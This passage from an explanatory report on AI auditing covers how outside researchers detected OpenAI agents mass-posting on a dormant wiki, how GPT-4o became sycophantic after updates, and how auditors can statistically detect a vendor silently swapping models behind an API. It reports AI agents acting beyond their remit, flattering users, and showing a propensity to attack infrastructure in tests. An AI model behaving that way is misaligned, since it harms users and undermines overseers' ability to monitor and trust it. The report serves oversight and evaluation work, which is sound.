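Outsiders can sometimes find failures on their own when the traces are public. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages. The activity had stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, according to Fortune (2026). Citizen Digital's *OpenAI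 acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI had known for weeks without telling the public. If the agents had used a private server, outsiders would probably have found nothing.

Public databases of AI incidents add another distortion because many of their entries come from the news. For instance, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) is an entry in an international incident monitor, based on a press article about the launch of a model with strong hacking skills. A rise in such entries could mean more failures, more press coverage or more product launches. A company that discloses its failures will also look worse in such a database than one that doesn't.

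No record provides much evidence about harms that haven't happened yet. By the rule of three, a year without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about three a year. Minor incidents can still give warning, as the messages between OpenAI's agents did in May, but only if somebody recognises what they might lead to.

### How a result goes out of date

The parts of a deployed system can change separately. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch, all under the same name. It didn't proactively announce the update that made the model sycophantic because it expected the change to be subtle. In the last week of April 2025, "GPT-4o" referred in turn to the old model, the new model, the new model with a revised prompt, and the old model again. A test report that gave only the name and the month would not show which of these had been tested.

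The prompt change on 27 April removed much of the sycophancy overnight without altering the model. A vendor could make a model's behaviour worse just as quickly. The software around the model can matter even more. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt, it found that the model's propensity to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for ChatGPT's users, but a company that builds its own harness around the same model can't assume the same protection.

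The way people use a system also changes. OpenAI says that by 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Sycophancy does more harm in those conversations than in requests for code, so a 2024 assessment could have become outdated even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

Expiry conditions in audit reports are a sensible response, provided someone notices when a condition is met. The bank doesn't have to repeat everything after each change. A new model would invalidate its tests of the agent against the gate, but not its finding that engineers read changes before approving them. Doubling the number of changes each engineer had to approve would invalidate that finding, but not the tests.

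### Checking which model is answering

The bank controls its own gate, but it reaches the vendor's model only through an API, the interface that lets one company's software send queries to another's. The vendor could update the model, add hidden instructions, or switch to a smaller or compressed version that costs less to run, all without changing the model's name in the API.

Comparing single answers won't reveal this, because most models generate words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. The bank has to compare many answers. On the day of the assessment, its evaluator could ask the model 200 times to name a colour and record how often the answer is "blue". Suppose the share is 60%, and it is 45% when the evaluator repeats the test three months later. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 300 comparisons, but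 with only 20 answers each time it could easily arise by chance.

A real check would use many different prompts, chosen because the model gives varied answers to them. The evaluator would then need a stricter threshold, because testing 100 prompts at the usual 5% level would raise about five false alarms even if the model were the same.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the vendor sent only one query in ten to the cheaper model, the gap in the example would shrink from 15 percentage points to 1.5. The number of answers needed grows with the square of the reduction, so the evaluator would need about 20,000 answers on each occasion instead of 200. Some APIs return the probability the model gave to each word, which can expose a change with far fewer queries. However, the vendor can stop providing them.

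If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the original and compare its answers with the API's. With a closed model, the evaluator needs answers recorded at the time of the assessment. An auditor could routinely save a set of these and keep the prompts secret, so that a dishonest vendor couldn't recognise them and send only those to the original model.

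A difference shows that something has changed, but not whether the change is dangerous. Even new hardware can slightly alter a model's answers. A match can't rule out a change that appears only with a rare trigger, so it is limited evidence too. For stronger assurance, the vendor could have the assessed weights digitally fingerprinted and use secure hardware to certify that the API is running that exact file. The certificate would also have to cover the system prompt and safeguards, since a vendor can change how an agent behaves without changing its weights.
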